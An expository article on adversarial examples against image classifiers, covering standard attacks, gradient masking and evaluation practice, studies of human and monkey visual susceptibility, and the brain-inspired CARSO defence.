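# Ideas from cognitive neuroscience in defences against adversarial images

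## Adversarial examples and how a defence is tested

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "truck" or "ostrich", from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually within a small fixed limit, so that the model gives a wrong answer. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) describes an early case in which Christian Szegedy and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph of a truck. The network then labelled it an ostrich, although the photograph looked unchanged to a human eye.

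People seem to be much harder to fool in this way, so researchers have looked to the brain for defences, borrowing ideas about memory, prediction, eye movements and the wiring of visual cortex. Experiments to test whether these ideas help are unusually easy to get wrong, and understanding why requires knowing how the attacks work.

### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest account of adversarial examples, which doesn't require a neural network. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and answers according to the sign of the total. For example, a grey picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, has 784 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). In this example, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a positive total means "7" and a negative one "3".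 One picture of a 7 has a total of +1.00, so the classifier gets it right.

Now let an attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the total by 0.031 × 0.05, or roughly 0.0016, which is next to nothing. But all 784 changes push the same way, and together they lower the total by 1.23. The new total is −0.23 and the label is now "3". (This supposes that no pixel was already too near black or white to move.)

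In general, if the largest allowed change to a pixel value is ε, the average size of a weight is m and there are n pixel values, an attacker can shift the total by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel value changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically moves by ε·m·√n, here about 0.04, or one twenty-eighth of the attacker's shift. This is why a classifier can tolerate visible graininess and still fail on a change that nobody notices.

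Goodfellow and colleagues tried the recipe on a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25. That is a much bigger change than 8/255, but people can still read the digits easily because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper.

It is less settled whether the same explanation covers deep networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the usual networks behave linearly enough, because designers build them that way to make training easier. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements that go against this. The path from a normal picture to its adversarial version crossed many of the network's linear pieces, and more of them than a path in a random direction did. The sum above is therefore probably not the full explanation for deep networks, although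 the attacks it inspired do work on them.

### What the attacker may do, and what the attacker knows

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. It is measured with a norm, which is a rule for expressing the size of the whole change as one number. The max norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like ordinary distance. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. The attack on the 7 above has size 0.031 in ℓ∞, 0.88 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.88 could make that same change, or could change just one pixel from black to almost white. For small colour images, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255.

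Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that such budgets describe real attackers poorly, since someone trying to get a picture past a filter doesn't have to keep every pixel within eight steps of the original. They defend the convention on the grounds that a model that fails within these limits will almost certainly fail outside them too. The limits also make it possible to check claims of robustness, and sometimes to show that a claim is impossible. For example, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so any report of a classifier doing better than guessing at that budget must be mistaken.

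A defended model's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack with a stated budget. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged, so any image the model already misclassifies also counts as a failure under attack.

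Ideally, a test would measure the share of images for which no allowed change alters the network's answer. For networks of realistic size, this usually takes too much computation. An attack gives only an upper bound on that share, because if it fails on 60% of the images, a better attack may fail on 40%, or on none. Trying changes at random is no substitute, because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion.

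The strength of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model and can at most send it images and read its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a similar model, which often fool the target too. Defence research mostly assumes a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everybody knows how it works. Some things may stay secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, but the attacker knows their distribution.

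An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test, after every detail of that defence has been fixed. Requiring one is stricter than requiring a white-box attack from a software library, because library attacks were developed against older defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without adaptive attacks to be of very little use. Even a test that includes them may mislead. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used well-known tools to defeat thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks by their inventors.

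### The standard attacks

Most attacks start from the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to increase it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture is a list of how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value became slightly brighter. The software that trains a network can compute this gradient with little computation.

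The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient. Consider three pixels with values 0.20, 0.99 and 0.50 and gradients +0.3, +0.001 and −2.1. With ε = 8/255, the first pixel rises to 0.231 and the third falls to 0.469. The second would rise to 1.021, but it stops at 1 because, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes, the result has to stay within the range of valid pixel values. Before that limit is applied, every step is the same size, even though the third pixel has about two thousand times the influence of the second. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient because, under the max norm, a full step on one pixel doesn't reduce the step allowed on another. For a linear classifier, FGSM is the same as the attack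 on the 7, and no attack within the budget can do better.

For a deep network the gradient changes as the picture changes, so one long step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short ones and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, y)) )

The step size α might be 2/255. Twenty such steps could change a pixel by 40/255, so after each step the projection, Proj, sets any pixel outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The attack usually starts at a random point within the budget and may restart from several. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They inferred that no other gradient-based attack was likely to do much better.

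That was somewhat optimistic, at least for PGD as people commonly run it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a thousand has this effect without changing any of its answers.

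Their remedy is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings that anyone can run without tuning:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls and then resumes from the best point so far, with cross-entropy as the loss;
- the same method with a different loss, which takes the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival and divides it by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score, so that rescaling the scores makes no difference (the attack aims in turn at nine wrong labels);
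- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, where the PGD variants look for the most harmful change within the budget;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack counts a defence as having failed on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds. This is stricter than reporting only the most successful attack, since different attacks may succeed on different images. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

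Some defences use randomness, for example by cropping the picture at random or switching off random units. The gradient then differs from one run to the next, and a step that helps against one random draw may do nothing against another. Expectation over transformation, or EoT, deals with this by averaging. If r stands for the random draw, the attacker runs the defence n times on the same picture and uses

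∇ₓ E[L(fᵣ(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(fᵣᵢ(x), y)

as the direction for the next step. The number of runs need not be large. Ten per step were enough for one defence that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined. The version of AutoAttack for randomised defences averages twenty gradients at every PGD step and leaves out FAB, whose results lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a slight random variation undoes them.

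### Gradient masking

A defence can defeat all gradient-based attacks without removing a single adversarial example. Suppose it rounds every pixel to the nearest of sixteen brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. But the levels are 17/255 apart, so a shift of 8/255 in a given direction moves about half of all pixels to the next level. The attacker's changes still reach the classifier, and the rounding enlarges them on those pixels. The defence has removed only the usual way of finding effective changes. Researchers call this gradient masking, where a model looks robust because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

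Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence's design can hide useful gradients from an attacker. The gradients may be missing or wrong, as with rounding. They may be random, which is the case that the attack method expectation over transformation (EoT) is meant to handle. Or they may vanish or explode because the defence feeds its output back into itself many times and so acts like a very deep network. Many brain-inspired mechanisms have one of these features, since they sample at random, settle over repeated cycles or fire in an all-or-nothing way. Defences that use them therefore need especially careful tests.

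The same authors devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to deal with missing gradients. The attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the model's answer, but replaces the step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For rounding, the approximation can be a function whose output equals its input. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it is usually good enough over many attack steps.

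Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking. Each is a result that ought to be impossible, or nearly so, if the attacks were working properly:

- a one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than PGD;
- a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures;
- random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none;
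- a larger budget does not bring more successes.

If any of these signs appears, something is wrong with the attack and the reported robust accuracy is probably too high, but masking may still be present when none appears. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, complain that researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that there was no masking, when some masked models show none of them. For a defence that relies on randomness, Carlini and colleagues also recommend repeating the attack with the random draw held fixed. If the attack fails even then, the fault probably lies in the attack, and the randomness has not yet been tested fairly.

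### Adversarial training and purification

The most direct defence is to train the model on adversarial examples that carry their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote this down as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the change δ within the budget that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part searches for weights θ that keep the average loss small under these changes. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of pictures, then adjusts the weights slightly towards labelling the altered pictures correctly. Each step needs new adversarial examples because the old ones become less effective as the weights change.

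If training computed the inner maximum exactly and the loss were small for every picture, no allowed change could fool the model on those pictures. But PGD only approximates the maximum, and the result depends on how good the approximation is. Training against a weak attack such as FGSM may only mask the network's gradients. Adversarial training is also slow because it runs so many attacks, and Mądry and colleagues found that it needs larger networks. It gives limited protection against changes under a norm that the training did not use. Researchers nevertheless use it as the standard for judging other defences.

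Purification leaves the classifier f unchanged and puts a generative model g, which has learned to produce realistic pictures, in front of it. The system first computes a cleaned picture g(x) and then classifies it, giving the answer f(g(x)). The generative model is meant to keep what makes the picture a truck and remove the attacker's changes, which no ordinary photograph contains.

A purifier g can look excellent when an attacker targets only the classifier f, but a white-box attacker targets the two together. *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness* (2023) describes an early cleaning network that removed adversarial noise well but could make the combined system easier to attack than the classifier alone. Purifiers are also hard to test because many use randomness and many repeated steps, both of which mask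 gradients. Diffusion models, which clean an image by removing noise in many small steps, have both features.

Athalye and colleagues studied a purifier that replaces each handwritten digit with the nearest one its generative model can produce. They found adversarial examples among the images the model can produce, so even a perfect purifier of this kind would pass them to the classifier unchanged.

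### The visual pathway

Vision begins in the retina, where light-sensitive cells turn light into electrical signals. These travel along the optic nerve to a relay station in the thalamus, deep in the brain, and from there to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. Cells in V1 respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular place and angle. The signals then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, on the underside of the brain, where cells respond to whole objects and faces. Signals that run from the eye towards IT are called feedforward signals. Feedback signals run the other way, from later areas to earlier ones and from V1 to the thalamus, and lateral connections join cells within one area. Much of this research relies on convolutional networks, which resemble the feedforward part of this system. They slide small filters over the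 picture, much as V1's simple cells each respond to one feature in one place, and then pool the results over neighbouring positions, as V1's complex cells do. Mumuni and Mumuni note that traditional networks of this type have neither feedback nor lateral connections.

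## How robust human vision is to adversarial perturbations

Defences that borrow from the brain are based on the assumption that human vision resists adversarial perturbations, which can mean three things. The first is that people ignore perturbations designed for machines, and at the usual perturbation budgets they mostly do. The second is that no small perturbation of any kind would fool a person, which is a far stronger claim with much less support. The third is that neurons in visual cortex respond steadily when an image changes slightly, which recordings from monkeys contradict. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others, mainly because nobody can attack a brain the way researchers attack a network.

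### Attacks on people are indirect

The strongest attacks need the gradient of the loss, which nobody can compute for a human observer because the strengths of all the connections in a person's brain are unknown. Researchers instead build the perturbation on an artificial network and show the result to people. This is a black-box attack, and the artificial network is a poor model of the human brain. If the perturbation does not affect people, we learn only that the attack did not transfer, not whether a perturbation made for people would work.

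An attacker could in principle estimate the gradient for a human viewer by changing one pixel value at a time and recording the person's answer, but this is impractical. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at two seconds per showing, a single step of PGD would take about 84 hours. The person would also probably give the same answer every time, because no single pixel matters enough to change it.

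People cope well with random noise, but that says little about directed changes and cannot rule out adversarial examples for humans. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) cites a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, that makes some mistakes under ordinary noise will also have adversarial examples. Suppose that a viewer's boundary between "dog" and "cat" is flat in the space of all pictures, and that heavy grain, with a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel value, makes the viewer err on 1% of noisy copies of a dog photograph. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and its standard deviation is also 0.2. If it crosses the boundary 1% of the time, the boundary must be 2.33 × 0.2, or about 0.47, away in ℓ2 distance. The noise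 as a whole has an ℓ2 size of about 78, so a directed change less than a hundredth as large would fool the viewer every time. This does not prove that people have such weak points, because human boundaries may not be flat and some human errors are lapses of attention.

The experiments below limit perturbations using different norms. For an image with 150,528 values, the usual limit of 8/255 per value allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 12.

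### Perturbations made for ordinary networks

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to make perturbations that were as likely as possible to transfer from networks to people. They built each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. Some of these networks had an added first layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. The perturbation limit was 32/255, four times the usual one and large enough for people to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then saw ten high-contrast noise patterns, called masks, and then chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

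People made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on clean ones or on pictures with the same perturbation added upside down. The upside-down control has the same amount of noise but breaks the match between noise and picture, so the extra mistakes suggest that the pattern itself had an effect. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with the perturbation the right way up than upside down. The effect was modest. Veerabadran and colleagues put the extra error over the upside-down control at between 4 and 9 percentage points, apparently using the same data, since their participant numbers match these exactly.

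Another condition tested whether the perturbation merely degrades the image. The experimenters took a photograph of something else, such as an airplane, perturbed it towards "dog" or "cat" with a budget of 40/255, and asked people to choose between those two labels. People chose the targeted label more often than chance, which loss of quality alone would not explain, since it would not favour one wrong label over the other.

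Another approach is to ask people to guess how a machine would label an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 "fooling images", meaningless-looking patterns that a network confidently labels as, for example, a bagel or a pinwheel. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the bagel, 91% of participants still picked its first choice more often than chance. When people chose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. People did about as well when simply asked "What is this?"

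Most of these images were not restricted to small perturbations, and guessing a machine's mistake does not show that a person would make it too. The closest to ordinary adversarial examples were 100 handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels altered. Participants had to say which digit, other than the original, the machine had classified each image as, so they could not answer with the original digit as they normally would.

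*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) argued that even the agreement between people and networks on fooling images was weak. It varied greatly between people and between images, and much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features. For example, someone who has to label an orange blob as either a bagel or a pinwheel might choose the bagel because of its colour. Agreement fell to near chance in experiments that controlled for the choice of images, the alternative labels, the attack and the training data. Zhou and Firestone's comparison with the network's second choice answers part of this objection, since bagels and pretzels are similar in colour, but it does not show that people see either object in the blob.

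Later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues are more informative about small perturbations. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a named class. In one experiment, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose the more cat-like version. Because the original photograph shows neither a cat nor a truck, even a faint influence of the perturbation can be detected. Asking about trucks instead, with the same pair, shifted the choices the other way, so a general preference for sharper or cleaner pictures is an unlikely explanation.

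Each of three such experiments had almost 400 participants and used perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. In all three, people made the choice that the networks predicted more often than chance, by an average of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points, and the effect grew with the budget. At 2/255, people in the omelette-style experiment made the predicted choice on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations.

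Perturbations made for machines therefore affect human perception, even at a quarter of the usual budget. But 52% is only about two percentage points above chance, and the effect appeared only when people were forced to answer a question that the picture did not settle. When the same researchers asked directly what a picture showed, people made few errors even at 16/255. This resistance does not depend on failing to see the change. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) surveyed 330 participants, using a picture changed by 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image and one changed by 1/255 as its hard case.

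Resemblance to the brain did not make a network better at predicting these choices, which matters for brain-inspired design. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one based on self-attention, a mechanism from language processing that relates every part of the picture to every other part. Self-attention has no close counterpart in visual cortex, yet people found that network's perturbations more convincing in a direct comparison. They followed the edges in the picture more closely, and the network relied more on shape. The researchers concluded that people and networks probably share a sensitivity to subtle statistics of natural images, regardless of how they are wired.

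### Perturbations found through robust networks

The perturbations discussed so far came from networks that were not especially robust. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran PGD on adversarially trained networks, as well as on an ordinary network of the same design, and showed the resulting images to 119 people online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and people then chose one of nine animal categories.

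Perturbations generated with an ordinary network had very little effect on people's answers. But when a robust network guided the perturbations, with an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same budget, left people at the baseline rate. Disrupting people as often as a comparable robust network took roughly twice as large a change, so people were still more robust, but not by much.

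These effects are large, but so is the budget, which is about two and a half times the ℓ2 size that 8/255 allows on such a picture and ten times the budget that the most effective guide network had trained against. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, had already objected to earlier experiments with budgets above about 20, because at that size anyone can change what people see by pasting a small object into the picture. On this view, a dog picture given the features of a crab is no longer simply a dog picture, and a person who says "crab" is not mistaken. The blending control only partly answers this objection, because blending in a faint copy of a whole photograph is a cruder way to change what people see than pasting in a small object.

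I doubt that experiments alone can settle who is right. -- 

Researchers usually judge whether an image's label is still correct by what an unhurried person calls the image, but this test gives no independent answer when the attack targets people. Whether or not the label is still correct, people went from almost unaffected to almost always disrupted under the same perturbation budget when the researchers changed the network that designed the perturbation. People's earlier apparent robustness was therefore at least partly due to weak attacks.

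Robust networks are also imperfect stand-ins for people, so a better stand-in might find smaller changes that affect human judgements. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch with 1,008 pictures from an image generator, rather than small perturbations of photographs. A search adjusted the generator's input until two of four robust classifiers gave confident and conflicting answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so the classifiers' agreement with people had to average 50%. In simulations, a classifier with human-like category boundaries reached about 86%, but all four classifiers stayed between 48.6% and 51.3%. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which the search had not targeted,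 agreed with individual people on 67.3% of trials, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%.

No comparable search has targeted a human observer. Reznik and colleagues, following a suggestion by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, note that each person may have their own weak points, which stay hidden because targeting one observer is so difficult. Better models of individuals might make such targeting easier. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) reports some success in using limited behavioural data to fit networks to differences between observers.

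### Attacks on neurons in monkey cortex

Electrodes give a more direct view of the visual system than button presses do. Guo and colleagues recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of a macaque, where a site is the small area around one electrode and usually takes in several neurons. They defined the sensitivity of site i to changes of a picture x as

sᵢ(x, ε) = max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of | rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ) |

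where rᵢ is the site's response. They averaged this over many pictures and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures, which made sites comparable with units in a network.

They could not compute the maximum for a real neuron, so they approached it in rounds. They fitted a robust network to predict the sites' responses, ran PGD on the fitted model, showed the monkey each resulting image for 100 milliseconds, and refitted the model to the new recordings before the next day's session. The attacks improved steadily over six days. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, the responses shifted 2.7 times as much on the last day as on the second.

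IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the output of an ordinary network, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The researchers attacked the networks with full knowledge of their weights but could attack the monkey's brain only through an approximate model, so the true sensitivity of the IT sites can only be higher than measured.

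A perturbation budget of 1 is too small to turn one pixel from black to white, which takes 1.73. When 50 people tried to tell images changed by this much from the originals, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At an average budget of 4, an attack could make a site respond as strongly to the category that normally drove it least as to the one that drove it most. At a budget of 10, still below the usual limit, sites fired at about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the categories that normally drove them most.

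Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that perception can be so steady when the neurons underlying it are not. They suggested that perception may be less robust than it seems, or that some later stage corrects the errors. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox unless a few neurons represent the category on their own. In a layered system, robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for robust behaviour.

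A simple calculation partly supports them. Suppose that a later area averages 1,000 sites that vary independently. Shifting one site by three standard deviations moves the average by only a tenth of the average's standard deviation. Shifting all 1,000 sites by a tenth of a standard deviation in the same direction moves it by about three. The effect on perception therefore depends on whether an attacker can move many neurons together, but Guo and colleagues attacked one site at a time.

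In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) altered pictures to shift the activity of groups of about ten IT sites in three macaques. They aimed to move each group's activity in a chosen combined direction while disturbing it as little as possible otherwise. The activity moved by 2.7 standard deviations on average in the chosen direction, about two and a half times the unwanted movement. Each picture needed its own perturbation, and the effects were smaller than the model predicted. The changes looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers, who did not test what the monkeys perceived. Ten sites are also very few compared with the roughly ten million neurons in IT.

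Neither of these experiments measured behaviour, but Veerabadran and colleagues describe one that did. Yuan and colleagues used a model of face-selective IT neurons to design altered pictures, which shifted the choices of both monkeys and people as predicted. Those changes had ℓ2 sizes between 21 and 43, however, and Guo and colleagues call them clearly visible. There is less evidence about human cortex. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) applied small perturbations to models fitted to human brain scans, and notes that the effect of such noise on the scanned brain regions is unknown.

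The monkey recordings thus rule out the idea that perception is stable because individual IT sites are stable. A robust code spread over many neurons could still explain the stability, as could correction at a later stage. Perception may also have weaknesses that nobody has yet found.

### Brief exposure and feedback

Elsayed and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations influenced people who saw a picture for 63 milliseconds before a mask replaced it, while people with time to study the same pictures generally saw no change in category. Feedback and lateral signals need time, so brief, masked presentation should leave the brain working more like a feedforward network. The contrast has therefore encouraged the idea that feedback may correct the effects of the perturbations, as theories such as predictive coding suggest.

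Elsayed and colleagues offered both this explanation and a rival one, that people with more time to look may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations. The attacks were made using feedforward networks, so they might transfer to the brain while it briefly behaves like one and fail once feedback begins. Feedback would then change which perturbations work without making the viewer less vulnerable overall.

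Effects also show up at short exposures because people are less sure of what they saw, so a weak influence can change their answer. When people can study a picture, they get nearly everything right, which leaves little room for such an influence. Elsayed and colleagues chose short exposures partly for this reason. Besides allowing feedback, longer viewing allows eye movements and gives people more time to gather evidence.

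The evidence that unhurried viewers resist these pictures is limited. The long-viewing figure in the original experiment came from an email survey of 13 people about a single picture of a spider. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, 50 people misclassified 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of controls. That gap of 4.6 percentage points is within the range they reported for brief exposure. They caution that the large perturbations may have caused some of the errors by hiding important parts of some pictures, but the result gives little reason to think that more viewing time removes the effect.

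Longer viewing also did little to help against stronger attacks. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found that the disruption caused by their perturbations barely changed between exposures of 100 and 800 milliseconds, with no mask to interrupt processing. If feedback does protect people, it helped little there, although a perturbation budget of 30 may have altered the pictures too much for any mechanism to recover the original category.

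Researchers could separate the two explanations by building perturbations on networks with feedback and showing the perturbed images to people with unlimited viewing time. If these perturbations fooled people at sizes where those built on feedforward networks fail, the apparent protection would have come from the feedforward perturbations not transferring to people.

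## Recall of synthetic observations in the CARSO defence

Recall, a well-studied ability of the brain, lets people picture things that are not in front of them. A defence called Counter-Adversarial Recall of Synthetic Observations (CARSO) does something similar with a classifier. It takes the activity that an input image sets off inside the classifier, generates several new images from that activity, and combines the classifier's labels for those images instead of using its label for the original. *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi, 2023) reports that this raises robust accuracy far above that of the classifier alone, in one case from 39% to 67%. However, nearly all the reported robustness depends on the formula that combines the labels, and that formula may simply have defeated the attacks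 used to test it.

### Recall as reconstruction

People partly reconstruct an event when they remember it. In the 1930s the psychologist Frederic Bartlett found that people who retold an unfamiliar story changed it to fit their own expectations. The Harvard psychologist Daniel Schacter developed this idea into an account called constructive memory. On this account, the brain stores an event as scattered pieces, such as sights, sounds and feelings, and remembering means putting some of them back together and filling the gaps with general knowledge. People sometimes fill the gaps wrongly. For example, after hearing a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream", many people confidently remember hearing "sleep", which was not on it. Schacter argues that such errors are a side effect of a useful process, which also lets people recombine pieces of the past to imagine events that have not happened. Some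 patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure needed to form new memories of events, have trouble with both remembering and imagining.

The hippocampus is also where most theories locate pattern completion, the recovery of a whole memory from part of it. In 1971 David Marr proposed that connections among neurons in the hippocampus could do this, and later work concentrated on a region called CA3, where neurons connect heavily to one another. A toy network shows how it might work. Suppose that a memory is a pattern over six neurons, with pᵢ = +1 if neuron i is active and −1 if it is silent, and that learning sets the connection between neurons i and j to pᵢ·pⱼ. A cue s then puts five neurons in the right state and one in the wrong state. Each neuron adds up its input from the others and takes the sign of the total:

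Σⱼ≠ᵢ pᵢ pⱼ sⱼ = pᵢ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ sⱼ

The other five neurons all match the memory, so the wrong neuron's input is 5pᵢ and it switches to the right state. Each of those five has four neighbours that match and one that doesn't, so its input is 3pᵢ and it stays as it was, which means one step restores the memory. A network that stores many patterns is less reliable because the patterns interfere with one another.

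Experiments on mice support this role for CA3. In 2002 Kazu Nakazawa, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues bred mice whose CA3 neurons lacked a receptor that helps strengthen connections. The mice could find a hidden platform in a pool when all the usual landmarks were in view, but they did poorly when most were gone.

Recalling a picture also activates some of the neurons that respond to seeing it. In 2000 Gabriel Kreiman, Christof Koch and Itzhak Fried recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for treatment. Some neurons in and around the hippocampus responded selectively both when patients looked at certain pictures and when they imagined them. Of the neurons that were selective in both conditions, 88% had the same preference in each.

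These findings suggest treating an adversarial example as a damaged cue. A system might complete it into a familiar image without the attacker's changes, then process the result with the same components that processed the altered image.

### From activations back to pictures

CARSO has two parts. The classifier is a convolutional network of a common type, WideResNet-28-10, which other researchers had already adversarially trained. The purifier is a generative model, and the only information it has about the received picture is the classifier's internal representation. For small colour pictures, CARSO works as follows:

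1. The classifier processes the picture, and the system records the activations in 26 of its layers.
2. Small networks compress these activations into 512 numbers, where the picture itself had 3,072.
3. The purifier combines the 512 numbers with 128 random ones and draws a new picture.
4. It repeats this with fresh random numbers until there are eight reconstructions.
5. The same classifier produces scores for all eight, and a formula combines the scores into one answer.

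The purifier is a conditional variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from the code. In a variational autoencoder the code is random, and training keeps its distribution close to plain noise, so that afterwards one can discard the encoder, feed noise to the decoder and get a new picture. "Conditional" means that the decoder also receives some extra information about what to draw, which here is the compressed activations. Training minimises a loss of the form

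L = −log p(x | z, c) + β · KL( q(z | x′, c) ‖ N(0, I) )

Here x is the clean picture, x′ the version that the classifier received, c the compressed activations that x′ produced, and z the random code. The loss is large when the decoder's output differs from the clean picture, or when the encoder's distribution of codes, q, differs from standard normal noise, N(0, I), as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). The factor β is zero early in training so that the decoder first learns to reconstruct pictures. β then increases.

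Ballarin and colleagues trained the purifier on a mixture of clean and altered pictures, always with the clean picture as the target. They made the altered ones by attacking the classifier with FGSM and with 40 steps of PGD, using either the full budget of 8/255 or a smaller one. In early trials on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, a purifier trained only on PGD examples did poorly on clean pictures and remained vulnerable to FGSM and to smaller changes. Batches that each contained a single type of attack also gave worse results than mixed batches.

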